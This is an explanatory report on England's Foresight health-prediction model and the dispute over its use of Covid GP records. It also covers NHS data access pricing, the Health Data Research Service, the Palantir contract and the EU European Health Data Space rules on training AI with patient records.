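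Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's history, as Comet and Delphi-2M do. Each prediction is one of about 40,000 codes for diagnoses, operations, drugs and other items. *Foresight* (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson, 2025) describes a model with 243 million weights that took four days to train on eight Nvidia A10 chips. At an assumed US$2 per chip per hour, training would have cost about US$1,500. The records and permission to use them were much harder to get than the computing power.

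ZME Science reported that Foresight was based on Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The researchers used Llama's published network architecture but started from random weights, so Foresight contains nothing that Meta's model learned from the internet. Nobody could therefore argue that most of Foresight's value existed before it was trained on the records.

Amazon Web Services and Databricks, an American data company, supplied the computing. According to NHS England, neither company could see the data, the model or its outputs. Ellershaw and colleagues add that the companies had no influence over the research questions. Both companies were able to advertise their part in a national health project.

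Published figures for the dataset's size differ. NHS England counts about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events. The team's 2025 slides give the same number of people but about 8 billion events. *Foresight-SDE*, a research poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 51 million people and 13 billion events. medConfidential used 55 million people in 2026. Nobody has explained the differences, which may come from different versions of the dataset or different rules for including patients.

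### How Covid data came to train a general model

NHS England's predecessor began collecting the GP data in 2020, on the promise that it would be used only for Covid. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the data protection regulator, the ICO, describes the dataset as the entire coded GP history of every patient who hadn't opted out at their surgery.

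Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that supports research on health records, ran a group of universities studying Covid and heart disease. Under a single agreement with the NHS, the group's own board decided which projects could go ahead, usually within about a month. Foresight was one of more than 100 such projects. medConfidential complains that this route bypassed NHS England's independent Advisory Group for Data and a panel of GP representatives, both of which should have reviewed the use of GP records.

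NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a London research centre, announced the national model on 7 May 2025. On 29 May, a joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) emailed NHS England, asking it to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO.

David Wrigley of the BMA said doctors hadn't known that NHS England was using the Covid data to train an AI model, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. Kamila Hawthorne, then chair of the RCGP, worried about the use of data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). NHS England replied that patient privacy was central to the project and that it had met the committee to discuss its controls. It agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

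NHS England also ended the separate approval route, as medConfidential found in the advisory group's minutes for 5 June. A week later the group reviewed the pending projects that HDR UK's board had already approved, and declined to support most of them. These refusals are good evidence that the board had been more lenient than the normal process, though they don't show whether Foresight itself broke the rules.

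### Whether Foresight was Covid research

The team had a reasonable case that Foresight was Covid research. Its entry in a public register, HDR UK Gateway's *CCU078*, describes it as a model of patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic". The researchers planned to predict the risk of about 1,500 diseases in the 30 days after a Covid infection, and over the whole of 2023. The pandemic also harmed people who never caught the virus, for example by delaying their operations, so research into its effects could justify using a wide range of records.

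medConfidential says the project's promoters barely mentioned the Covid restriction until the outcry. That seems overstated, because Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported the restriction on 8 May, one day after the announcement and three weeks before the doctors' email.

However, the first aim on the team's slides was to show that the NHS could use national data to train AI models at scale, and Covid outcomes came second. NHS England also listed uses beyond Covid among the team's plans. A purpose limit is easy to apply to a study of heart attacks after Covid, but harder to apply to a model, because one that can predict those heart attacks can also predict heart attacks in general. The planned tests were plausibly Covid research, but the training went well beyond what GPs could have expected when they supplied the data.

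### What the investigations found

NHS England doesn't appear to have published the result of its review. Its page on Foresight, last edited on 14 July 2025, describes the project as paused and gives no outcome.

medConfidential sent its complaint to the ICO on 6 July 2025, when the regulator was already looking into the BMA's concerns. Someone then requested the regulator's correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, and the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that it withheld part of the information that September.

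The only public account of the ICO's conclusion seems to be medConfidential's. It says HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made all the decisions, and the ICO accepted that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, so the complaint against HDR UK ended. It also says the ICO found that the project hadn't followed NHS England's rules. Without the ICO's report, it is impossible to tell whether the ICO found a breach of data protection law or only of internal procedure.

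The group argues that a paper the researchers released in August 2026 contradicts HDR UK's defence, because it lists the email address of HDR UK's data centre as the first contact for anyone who wants the data. An email address is weak evidence of control. The board's power to approve or reject projects is better evidence that HDR UK shared in the decisions.

HDR UK said at a conference in July 2025 that it had responded to medConfidential's concerns, but it doesn't seem to have published a detailed reply. In a strategy document, HDR UK lists Foresight among its activities to support AI developers.

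The project was still paused when medConfidential wrote about it in 2026. The group says that HDR UK has asked to move its data processing to a smaller environment in Wales, and that a new legal direction now allows wider use of the Covid GP data. The direction may make it easier to approve a new version of Foresight, but it can't show that the original training followed the rules. According to medConfidential, the team has never put Foresight to the advisory group.

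### A model without published results

The August 2026 paper doesn't report how well Foresight works. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, the researchers explain that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, generated predictions and calculated overall scores. The scores stayed in the secure environment because the researchers hadn't asked NHS England to check and release them.

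The team had planned a sensible set of tests. One was the Brier score, which measures how far predicted risks were from what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted risk for patient $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient developed the disease and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. A predicted risk of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the patient develops the disease and 0.64 if not.

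A low score can be misleading when a disease is rare. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, a useless model that gives everyone a risk of zero scores 0.001, which looks excellent. The researchers therefore also planned to compare Foresight with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, using only the codes in each record, not their order. If Foresight did no better, there would be little reason to train it on a whole country's histories. The researchers also planned to compare Foresight's accuracy across ages, sexes and ethnic groups.

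medConfidential asks what evidence lay behind the enthusiasm of 2025, when two government ministers praised the project. The May announcement mostly described what the model *could* do, which was fair for a pilot. NHS England went further on its own page, where it says Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits" for healthcare. It has published no results to support that.

### Whether the weights are personal data

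The records are personal data even without names. medConfidential gives the example of a woman with three children, whose record still contains the dates of the births. About 1,500 women give birth in England on an average day. If all of them had a second child within the next 1,000 days, only one or two would share any given second date, and a third date would almost always single out one mother. An approved user who knew her children's birthdays could find the rest of her medical history.

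In law, whether people are identifiable also depends on what the holder of the data can work out. In 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled for the ICO in a case about a cyber attack on the retailer DSG, in which thieves took customers' card details (Bevan Brittan, 2026). The court considered whether the company, not the thieves, could identify people. By the same reasoning, NHS England can't treat coded records as anonymous merely because a researcher would struggle to put names to them.

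Weights are a harder case because nobody can read them as a record. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, decided that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract a person's data by attacking the weights or prompting the model. Hamburg's regulator had argued earlier that year that a language model's weights don't store personal data at all, though its outputs may contain some. Neither view binds Britain, but the board's test is more useful because it depends on evidence about the particular model.

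Foresight is far too small to store a full copy of the records it was trained on. It has about four weights for each of the 57 million people, which is eight to nine bytes per person at two bytes a weight. The records contain 8 billion events, or about 140 per person on average, and a plain list of codes for that many events would take up roughly 270 bytes. The model therefore cannot retain most of this detail, but it could still memorise some unusual histories.

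One way to find out is to train a second model without a particular patient's record and compare the probabilities that the two models give to a diagnosis in it:

$$m = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}$$

If the original model puts a patient's chance of a rare disease at 60% and a second model, trained without that patient's record, puts it at 2%, the 58-point difference came from the record. If both give 60%, the estimate came from other people's histories. The researchers could not test 57 million patients one by one, but they could leave out several thousand at a time, and each new training run would take only four days. In 2025, medConfidential complained that the team had not assessed how it would prove that the model contained no personal data.

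Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that the harm from a leak depends on what someone must already know to extract the data and on what they learn from it. They imagine a public image generator that produces a near-copy of a real patient's brain scan from an ordinary prompt. The scan alone may do little harm, but the leak is more serious if someone can link the scan to a particular hospital's cancer clinic. Even learning that a person was in the training data can reveal a sensitive condition if everyone in the data had it. Foresight poses little of this last risk because its training data included almost everyone in England.

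A model can also produce a realistic history that matches a real one by coincidence. Testers therefore need the original records for comparison. For Foresight, that means testing inside NHS England's environment before any release. Tonekaboni and colleagues find that American and European law gives limited guidance on how much leakage is acceptable, so the body that holds the model must largely decide this itself.

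### Letting the weights out

By July 2025, NHS England had refused every request to export the model, according to medConfidential, which understood that it was in a locked folder. Like UK Biobank's limits on exports, these refusals protect patients and the public's bargaining position, but they keep the model out of hospitals. If the weights are personal data, NHS England would need a lawful basis for giving them to anyone, and the recipient would take on legal duties to patients. If they are anonymous, data protection law does not restrict them, and the public depends on the terms of the licence.

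medConfidential thinks that knowledge should leave the environment and large models should stay. It points to the RECOVERY trial, which found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, helped some Covid patients. Doctors could act on that finding without receiving anybody's data. This approach suits research that ends in a simple rule for treatment, but it would waste much of what Foresight is meant to do, which is to estimate 1,500 different risks for each individual.

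Hospitals could instead send a patient's history to a model inside the environment and get back a prediction. NHS England would keep the weights, could charge outside users and could withdraw a faulty version everywhere at once. But it would have to run a reliable service around the clock and watch for people using repeated prompts to learn about someone else. HDR UK's programmes include work on checking models before they leave secure environments, which may also make a controlled release easier.

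### Patients who had opted out

Patients who had opted out through their GP surgery weren't in the Covid GP dataset, but ZME Science reported that this choice didn't cover other datasets, such as hospital admissions. England also has a national opt-out from secondary use, but the NHS didn't apply it to pandemic research, so someone who had used both opt-outs could still have hospital records in the training data. medConfidential accepts that the pandemic exception was legitimate in the emergency, but the exception no longer holds if Foresight wasn't really Covid research.

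Because Foresight is cheap to train, NHS England could retrain it every year without the records of people who had since opted out, and destroy the old version. This would be a much better answer to patients than telling them it is too late. It is possible only because no company or hospital has a copy of the old weights.

### What the pause has cost patients

No hospital has used Foresight to treat a patient, and no published finding has come from its predictions. The main lasting benefit may be the computing cluster the researchers set up, the first in NHS England's environment with several graphics chips. It could help later projects if it remains available. Foresight is getting out of date because its records end in December 2023.

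Companies weren't taking the profits, so a royalty or a free licence would have made no difference. The researchers lacked a permission that GPs and patients recognised, and without it they couldn't release even a table of accuracy scores. Independent review in 2023 would have taken time, but probably less than the roughly 18 months the project has been on hold.

Defenders of the pause can point to the mass opt-out from the 2021 plan for GP records. If patients conclude that "Covid only" means very little, more of them may opt out, and future research will suffer. The argument against the pause is that the training has already happened, so withholding the scores doesn't restore anyone's privacy and stops the public from learning whether the model was worth the risk. But if the scores are released, other researchers might decide that they can skip a review and publish anyway.

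NHS England could reasonably ask the advisory group to consider releasing only the overall scores from the planned Covid tests. Averages across thousands of patients, once checked, reveal very little about any one of them. The model's weights could stay locked, and any further use would need a new application. The new Health Data Research Service, which is due to handle access to national records, would then know whether a model like this is worth building again.

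## How England now prices and controls access to NHS records

Each trust that dealt with Sensyne Health agreed its own terms, guided by little more than a 2019 government principle that such deals should be fair. In 2023 NHS England published more detailed advice, the Value Sharing Framework. Since then the government has set up a company, the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), to become the main point of access for researchers. It is now clear that companies must pay for access to NHS records, but how much of a model's later earnings should come back to the NHS is still undecided.

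### The Value Sharing Framework

NHS England's *Value Sharing Framework for NHS data partnerships* (2023) has four principles. The cost of access shouldn't prevent good uses of data. The NHS should always charge a fee to recover its costs. The fee should depend on what the user does with the data, not on whether the user is a company or a university. The NHS should also seek a fair share of any resulting value, in proportion to its contribution, which can include clinical and analytical expertise as well as records.

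These principles are compulsory in some national programmes, including the NHS's secure data environments, but only "strongly recommended" for a deal between one hospital and one company. Under the 2019 principles, NHS bodies should not enter exclusive arrangements, which would rule out a licence like deCODE's in Iceland.

A company can pay the NHS's share as an upfront lump sum, a subscription, milestone payments or a royalty on revenue. If the research isn't commercial, the contract can include a "consent to commercialise" clause, which lets the NHS negotiate a share later. Such a clause would matter if somebody wanted to sell a university model like Foresight.

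The framework doesn't settle who should own inventions. NHS England promised separate guidance on intellectual property, so each contract still has to state who owns a trained model and its weights.

### A fee and a royalty compared

Suppose a company wants to train a model that predicts heart failure, and providing access costs the NHS £80,000 in staff time and computing. The company pays this amount whatever happens. The two sides then agree that the NHS's records and expertise will account for a fifth of the product's value. If profit is 10% of sales, a fifth of the profit is 2% of sales.

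A successful product would have total sales of £40 million, so a 2% royalty would bring in £800,000. But the product has only a one-in-five chance of success, and the money would arrive after about seven years. In pounds, the royalty is worth

$$\frac{p\,r\,S}{(1+d)^t} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.02 \times 40{,}000{,}000}{1.035^7} \approx 126{,}000$$

today, where $p$ is the chance of success, $r$ the royalty rate, $S$ the total sales, $t$ the wait in years and $d$ the yearly discount for waiting, here the Treasury's usual 3.5%. On average, then, the royalty is worth as much as an extra £126,000 at the start.

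A single hospital should probably take the £126,000, because four times out of five the royalty would pay nothing. A national body with 100 such deals could expect about 20 successes and £16 million in royalties, so it could afford to wait.

The NHS's contribution is the least certain number in this example because the framework gives no method for measuring it. If the company argued that share down from a fifth to a twentieth, the royalty would fall to 0.5% of sales and its present value to about £31,000.

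NHS England's *Practical applications of the Value Sharing Framework* (2023) expects royalties in only a minority of deals, particularly where the partner prefers them, on the grounds that royalties could put researchers off. But this lets the company, which knows more about the product than the NHS does, choose how to pay. A company that expects large sales will prefer a fixed sum, while one that doubts its product will prefer a royalty it may never owe. The NHS could end up with royalties mainly on the weakest products, although some promising start-ups that are short of cash would also choose them.

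### What changed with secure environments

Hospitals used to send researchers a copy of the records, but a secure data environment keeps the records where they are. The NHS research network has one national environment and 11 regional ones. Users can bring their own data and code, which staff check for patient identifiers and malicious software.

This lets the NHS end a company's access at once, without relying on the company to delete old copies. UK Biobank has had to rely on about 700 institutions to delete theirs.

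NHS England says the network's charges are mainly meant to recover costs, and any surplus can pay for new services, central coordination or local care. Standard charges are quicker to agree than negotiated ones, which helps small firms most. But in the heart failure example, an environment that recovered only its costs would collect £80,000 and forgo the share worth £126,000.

NHS England believes the NHS should first provide data that researchers want to use, and that larger shares of the benefits will follow. This makes sense for a service that still has to attract customers. However, companies that train models while prices are low could keep using them after prices rise, unless their contracts provide for later payments.

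### The Health Data Research Service

The government announced the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) in April 2025, with up to £600 million over five years, £500 million from the government and £100 million from Wellcome. Researchers now often have to apply separately to several bodies for records from different parts of the country. The service's chief executive, Melanie Ivarsson, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) inquiry in June that she wanted to cut the wait for records from months or years to weeks.

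Companies, universities and the NHS will all be able to use the Health Data Research Service (HDRS). The *Health Data Research Service candidate pack*, a recruitment document, promises access for industrial research with "clear value capture" to benefit the NHS and patients. By December 2025 officials had consulted 19 commercial organisations about possible commercial models, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Health Data Research Service* (2025).

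HDRS is a government-owned company, so, unlike UK Biobank, it must follow the Treasury's rules on public money as well as subsidy and procurement law. Ivarsson told the Lords that its charges would cover the full cost of the service and that it should be self-funding by about 2030. She planned to submit a commercial model to the government in late 2026.

Charging users the full cost could make access expensive. If HDRS cost £60 million a year to run in 2030, half its current average yearly funding, and supported 1,000 projects a year, each project would have to pay £60,000. UK Biobank has charged at most £9,000 for three years, plus computing. A £60,000 fee is trivial for a large drug company but could shut out a small university team, which would conflict with the framework's first principle.

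If HDRS only broke even, it would also have nothing to share, because all its income would go towards its own costs. Hospitals would get extra money only if HDRS made a surplus or took a share of what companies earned. Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister for health innovation, told the Science and Technology Committee in July that companies around the world should pay for access because the money "goes back into our health service". She said there had to be a commercial model but that "we do not yet know what that looks like".

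Nicola Blackwood, who chairs HDRS, said it was considering options including rights in inventions but had not yet decided. Its board will decide, with the agreement of the health department and the Treasury. Gill also wanted small firms and British businesses to benefit, but subsidy and procurement law may limit how far HDRS can favour them.

### Training AI models through HDRS

Ivarsson told the Lords that HDRS would allow AI training on health data only inside sealed environments. The data couldn't leave, HDRS would audit all activity, and any output would be reviewed before release. She compared the service to a reading library rather than a lending library. She said this was the position "at the moment", since the service was still working on its AI strategy.

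She didn't mention model weights, but for a public body that wants a return from trained models, whether the weights can leave HDRS matters more than the access fee. If HDRS treats weights as an output, a company could take its model away after a privacy review, and HDRS would then depend on the contract for any further payment. Keeping the weights inside would give HDRS the same continuing leverage that a biobank gets from banning exports, but hospitals would need a way to use the model there.

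One of the service's possible pilot projects would automate the checks on outputs. That would speed up ordinary research, but model weights would still need separate tests for memorised records.

### Who decides on GP records

HDRS is to be built mainly on GP records and national hospital, prescribing and death records. For now, each GP practice is the data controller for its own patients' records. Keep Our NHS Public (2024), a campaign group, understood from the plans for secure environments that GPs and hospitals would still have a say in who could use the records they supplied.

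Researchers now need the agreement of thousands of GP practices, but this may change. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, told the Science and Technology Committee that GPs would remain controllers of their own records but that HDRS would probably control the anonymised dataset that researchers use. He added that the Health Bill, then before Parliament, covered secondary uses. If the bill passes in that form, researchers may no longer need the practices' agreement. That would speed up access, but patients would lose the protection of GPs' power to refuse, which many were ready to use in 2021.

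### What companies and campaigners want

The drug industry wants HDRS to succeed and called for it, jointly with HDR UK, in January 2025. *Pharmaceutical industry priorities for the Health Data Research Service* (2026), from the ABPI, the industry's British trade association, cites an analysis for Wellcome that attributes the failure of earlier attempts to join up England's health data to fragmented infrastructure, lost public trust and a failure to involve researchers from the start. The NHS already seems to be losing customers because access is slow. Ivarsson told the Lords that many small firms haven't tried to get data in Britain because it takes so long, and that they often buy it abroad.

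Campaigners are more concerned about accountability. In *HDRS could be good* (2026), medConfidential calls for a single public register of every use of NHS data, including those approved by HDRS, and asks where the results of past projects are. A register would cost little compared with the rest of the service. If it also listed what each company had paid and given back, the public could check whether the NHS was getting a fair share.

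In December 2026, HDRS announced £7.2 million for eleven research projects (*Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments*, 2026). One will link 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider health records. Hospitals and universities lead the projects described in the announcement, so they will test whether HDRS can link records but provide little evidence of what companies would pay.

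### Why £10 billion a year isn't a sale price

Politicians and journalists often value NHS data at up to £10 billion a year. The figure comes from a 2019 report by the consultancy EY, which estimated that a well-organised set of NHS records could be worth as much as £5 billion a year to the NHS and bring patients a further £4.6 billion in benefits. These sums are forecasts of what the country might gain from using the data well, including savings in running the health service, better health and wider economic gains.

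A company would pay much less for the data than an estimate like EY's suggests. Suppose a model prevents 1,000 hospital stays a year that would have cost £3,000 each. The NHS saves £3 million and pays the company £2 million for the model. Developing and running it costs the company £1.5 million a year, so it can afford at most £500,000 a year for the data. An estimate like EY's would count the whole £3 million, plus the value of better health to the patients who avoided hospital.

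The £500,000 is also an upper limit, because competition from similar models would lower the product's price and leave the company less to spend on data.

EY separately suggested that a commercial organisation might value 55 million patient records at several billion pounds. This figure is closer to a market price, but it covers the whole collection, which the NHS has no plans to sell. The NHS offers non-exclusive access for particular projects, so the fees companies have paid would be much better evidence of what access is worth.

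### What the public accepts

NHS England tested its principles on the public in late 2022. The research company Britain Thinks surveyed 2,000 people online and ran three workshops. About 70% of those surveyed thought it appropriate for the NHS to recover the costs of access, and 7% thought it inappropriate. Similarly, 70% thought it appropriate for the NHS to share in the revenue from products that used its data.

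NHS England doesn't give the exact wording of the questions or explain how Britain Thinks chose the 2,000 people. People answering the revenue question had to assume that a company already has the data and is selling something, so someone who would prefer to keep companies out could still answer that the NHS should get a share. The result is good evidence that people want the NHS to receive money, but weak evidence that they are comfortable with companies making a profit.

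In the workshops, most participants supported a share of revenue but struggled to explain why it was fair. They assumed it would be a small part of the company's income that could help the NHS a lot. Some thought companies with large potential profits could pay higher fees, but participants didn't want to price out individuals or small organisations that weren't selling anything.

Ivarsson told the Lords that patients and the public were largely comfortable with commercial use if it served the public good and returned value to the health system. A fee that only covers costs arguably doesn't meet the second condition. Some NHS-linked services rely on better treatment as the return. Imperial College London's *Patients and the public FAQs*, for the iCARE secure environment, acknowledges that companies are likely to profit and says they must show how their research will benefit patients and the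 NHS.

### Palantir as a paid processor

The NHS also hires companies to handle records. In November 2023 it awarded a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to a group led by Palantir, an American data company. Palantir runs the Federated Data Platform, which connects information from separate hospital systems to help staff with tasks such as scheduling operations and managing waiting lists.

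Under data protection law, Palantir is a processor, so it may handle records only on the NHS's instructions. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, Palantir can't market NHS data, even in anonymised form, or use it to develop new products, "for example by training an AI model". The table compares Palantir with a company that trains a model through HDRS.

| | Company training a model through HDRS | Palantir |
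|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | The NHS |
| Permitted use of records | Approved research, including AI training | Running the platform for the NHS |
| Who owns what the company builds | Undecided | The NHS owns what it commissions, and Palantir keeps its existing software, Foundry |

The terms of Palantir's NHS contract are much clearer than those of DeepMind's 2015 agreement with the Royal Free, which left room for later research. Palantir isn't supposed to gain anything from the records beyond its fee, so there should be little benefit to share. But it can gain experience of running a national health platform, which could help it sell to other countries.

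The limits on data use haven't reassured everyone. In September 2026 James Frith, Gill's successor as health innovation minister, told MPs that mistrust of Palantir was leading patients to opt out of data sharing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, reported roughly 60,000 more opt-outs in four months. That is about one in 1,000 people in England, far fewer than the million who opted out within a month in 2021. Some of the 60,000 may have had other reasons for opting out.

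Opting out is also a poor way to avoid Palantir. The national opt-out doesn't cover a patient's own care, so Palantir's platform may still handle the records of someone who has opted out. The opt-out instead removes those records from medical research, including research unrelated to Palantir. An unpopular supplier can therefore reduce the value of the data HDRS hopes to charge for.

### The decision to keep Palantir until 2029

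The first three years of Palantir's contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform end in March 2027, and the government had until December 2026 to tell the company if it wanted to end the contract then. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) lists critics' concerns about the original tender, Palantir's values, the evidence of benefits and the difficulty of switching to another supplier. NHS England and Palantir reply that the tender was competitive, that the contract guards against dependence on Palantir and that the platform is improving services.

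In June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) urged the government to end Palantir's contract in 2027 and either build a replacement itself or find a British supplier. Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir* reported that the Health and Social Care Committee had asked for an alternative to Palantir by the spring, in the interest of public confidence.

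The evidence on benefits is disputed. According to NHS figures cited in *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to 'no improvement'* (Koopman, 2026), one of the platform's hospital tools cut delays by as much as 28%. That is the best result, so it doesn't show how much a typical hospital gained.

On 16 November Frith announced that the contract would run until March 2029, calling the two extra years "a bridge, not the destination". The government's reason was continuity of care, according to EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS*. Palantir welcomed the decision and said it would invest more in Britain.

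Ministers were reportedly advised that the NHS couldn't replace Palantir within four months. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, written for the campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) replies that the contract already requires Palantir to support the service for up to 24 months after it ends. This objection is strong because two years of support from March 2027 would have lasted until March 2029, when the extension ends, so the government could have ended the contract without switching the platform off.

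Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) treats the 2029 end date of Palantir's NHS contract as a victory for campaigners. Hegarty's *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026) is rightly more cautious. Stan's *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (2026) reports that Frith didn't say whether Palantir could bid for the new contract.

The timetable for replacing Palantir is also tight. The government plans to start the tender in the second half of 2027 and expects it to take 18 months. If the tender starts in July, the NHS will choose a supplier around January 2029 and have two months to move the platform. If it starts in December, the NHS will choose around June 2029, after Palantir's contract has ended. The NHS might then need Palantir's exit support or one of the two one-year extensions that the original contract allows. Imperial College London is leading an independent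 review of the platform, but its final report isn't due until 2029, too late for the government to use when writing the tender.

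## The European Health Data Space: access by law without royalties

The European Union (EU) has decided not to take a share of what companies earn from models trained on patient records, a question England has yet to settle for its health service. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS), under which hospitals and other holders must supply health records for approved uses, including AI training. A company that meets the conditions will have a right to train on the records and will pay a fee based on costs, with no royalty.

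The Regulation took effect on 26 March 2025, but most of the duties that matter for AI training begin later.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for countries to name their access bodies, and for the European Commission to set application forms and security requirements |
| 26 March 2029 | Companies can apply, and holders must supply most kinds of record |
| 26 March 2031 | Holders must also supply genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and data on social and behavioural influences on health |
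| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join the network linking national access bodies |

### From application to permit

A company applies to a health data access body, a public authority that each country must set up or appoint. Article 67 requires the company to describe the records it wants, what it will do with them, the benefit it expects and its safeguards. One application can cover several countries, but each country's body makes its own decision. Knowledge Ecology International (2026) explains that applicants must come from the European Economic Area or from a country that the EU recognises as offering access in return. An American developer with a subsidiary in Dublin therefore seems to qualify.

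Article 53 allows companies to use health records to train, test and evaluate algorithms as part of health research that aims to benefit people such as patients and clinicians. The research can be privately funded. A company could, for example, train a model to spot strokes on scans. Article 54 bans using the records to set insurance premiums, decide on job offers, advertise, or develop harmful or addictive products.

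If the application meets the criteria in Article 68 and poses no serious security risk, the access body must grant the permit. The criteria don't include the price of the finished product or what the public will earn from it.

The body has three months to decide. Holders then have three months to supply the records, and the body normally has two more to make them available, so a company could wait eight months. The body can extend each of the first two periods by up to three months, so the wait could grow to 14 months. England's Health Data Research Service is aiming for a much shorter wait, measured in weeks.

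### Whether the trained model can leave

The company must work in a secure processing environment, the EU's term for a secure data environment. Under Article 73, it can download only non-personal data, and the access body must review each download request.

The rules on permits and downloads don't mention model weights, so whether a company can take them away depends largely on whether they count as personal data. A company whose model passed the European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity could probably remove the weights and use them indefinitely. If the model had memorised the histories of patients with rare diseases, the company would have to retrain it or leave it in the secure processing environment.

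Taking personal data out of the secure processing environment can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €80 million. The fine gives companies a strong reason to protect patients' privacy, but a company that does so can take its trained model out without paying anything more.

A permit lasts up to 10 years and can be renewed once for up to 10 more. The access body must delete the records from the environment within six months of the permit's expiry, but this rule doesn't apply to a model already exported from it.

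### What the company owes in return

Article 62 ties fees to the cost of making the data available. They can cover assessing the application, preparing the records, replacing patients' names with codes, and the holder's work compiling the data. According to the Regulation's preamble, a public hospital shouldn't charge for collecting the records in the first place, although private holders may sometimes recover part of that cost. The taxpayers who funded the original tests and consultations therefore get nothing back through the fee.

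Suppose it costs €150,000 to provide a company with records for a stroke model. The company pays that amount whether the model fails or earns €50 million a year. A 2% royalty on those earnings would bring in €1 million a year. Countries can offer lower fees to some users in the EU, such as university researchers and very small firms.

The rules on fees, permits and users' duties don't give the public a share of revenue, a right to use the model or a copy of its weights. The preamble says research should lead to products at "affordable and fair prices", but Article 68 doesn't make this a condition of access. A permit can include "any specific conditions", so an access body might try to require free use of the model in public hospitals. The company could object that this was a fee in another form and so couldn't exceed the cost of providing the data.

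The European Union does require some non-monetary returns. Under Article 61, companies must publish their results within 18 months of finishing their work in the secure processing environment, unless the access body allows longer. The article doesn't define "results or output" for a trained model, so a company could probably publish accuracy figures and keep the weights secret. UK Biobank, by contrast, requires researchers to return the weights.

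The duty to publish is also hard to enforce. Article 64 sets fines for many breaches, but not for failure to publish. An access body can revoke the company's permit, which achieves little once training is over, or exclude the company from EHDS data for up to five years. Exclusion would be a serious threat only to a company that needed new records.

Companies must also report significant findings about a patient's health. If a developer found an untreated aneurysm on an old brain scan, it would tell the access body, which would tell the hospital. The hospital would inform the patient or their doctor under national rules, unless the patient had asked not to know. A company that fails to report a finding can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of turnover. It is less clear whether a prediction counts as a finding. If it does, a model that gave 100,000 people a high risk of stroke could overwhelm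 hospitals with warnings.

The preamble adds that a user who improves a dataset should return the improved version to the original holder free of charge. The improved version could be as useful as the labelled database that Moorfields kept, but Article 51 lets each country decide whether to make rules on improved data.

Access bodies must publish every application, permit and refusal. Every two years they must also report their income from permits and how many AI products came from the data. England has no single register like the one medConfidential has asked for, so the EU will be more transparent. But access bodies don't have to report what the products cost or earn.

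### Opting out

Under Article 71, patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. EU countries generally can't require patients' consent instead. The opt-out applies only to permits that an access body approves afterwards. If a company gets a 10-year permit in June 2029, a patient who opts out that July could remain in its data until 2039. Holders don't have to keep identifying details just to honour opt-outs, so a patient's data may stay in a dataset if the holder can no longer tell whose it is.

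Under Article 71, countries can pass laws that let public health bodies use the records of people who have opted out. The purpose must be public health, policymaking, official statistics or research of important public interest, and the body must have no other timely way to get the data. A company can use this exception when working for a public authority, but not for its own product. If a health ministry commissioned a rare-disease model from a company, the training data could include patients who had opted out. Article 71 doesn't settle whether the company could sell that model afterwards.

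### Companies must supply data too

The duty to supply data also covers private hospitals, drug companies, device makers and developers of wellness apps, but normally not individuals or microenterprises. A holder that deliberately withholds data faces daily penalties. If it keeps doing so, the access body can bar it from applying for other holders' data for up to five years while still requiring it to supply its own.

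A medical AI company that trains on hospital records may therefore have to let rivals use its clinical trial data. This would benefit the wider research community, but the list of data that holders must supply doesn't include trained models.

To protect trade secrets under Article 52, companies must tell the access body which parts of a dataset need protection and why. The body can then require a contract between the data holder and the user, or hide the sensitive parts. If a serious risk to the secret remains, the body must refuse access. A hospital might claim the same protection for a curated database, but the usual result would be access with safeguards, not a higher price.

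Countries can adopt stricter measures for genetic, molecular, wellness-app and biobank data to safeguard its "sensitivity and value". A government could try to use this wording to justify a rule like UK Biobank's on returning model weights. Nobody has tested whether that would be lawful.

### Finland's experience with Findata

In 2019, Finland became the first European country to pass its own law on secondary use, according to TEHDAS's *Country visit Finland* (2023). Its permit authority, Findata, handles requests that combine records from several public bodies or involve private care providers, according to Suomi.fi, the Finnish government's service portal.

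In 2024 Findata received 316 applications and made 340 decisions, according to Quantify Research's *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025). It granted 114 new permits and 183 permit amendments. Quantify, a private research company, received five of the new permits, or about 4%, for studies of diseases such as asthma and type 2 diabetes. Companies therefore use the system, but these figures don't show their overall share of permits.

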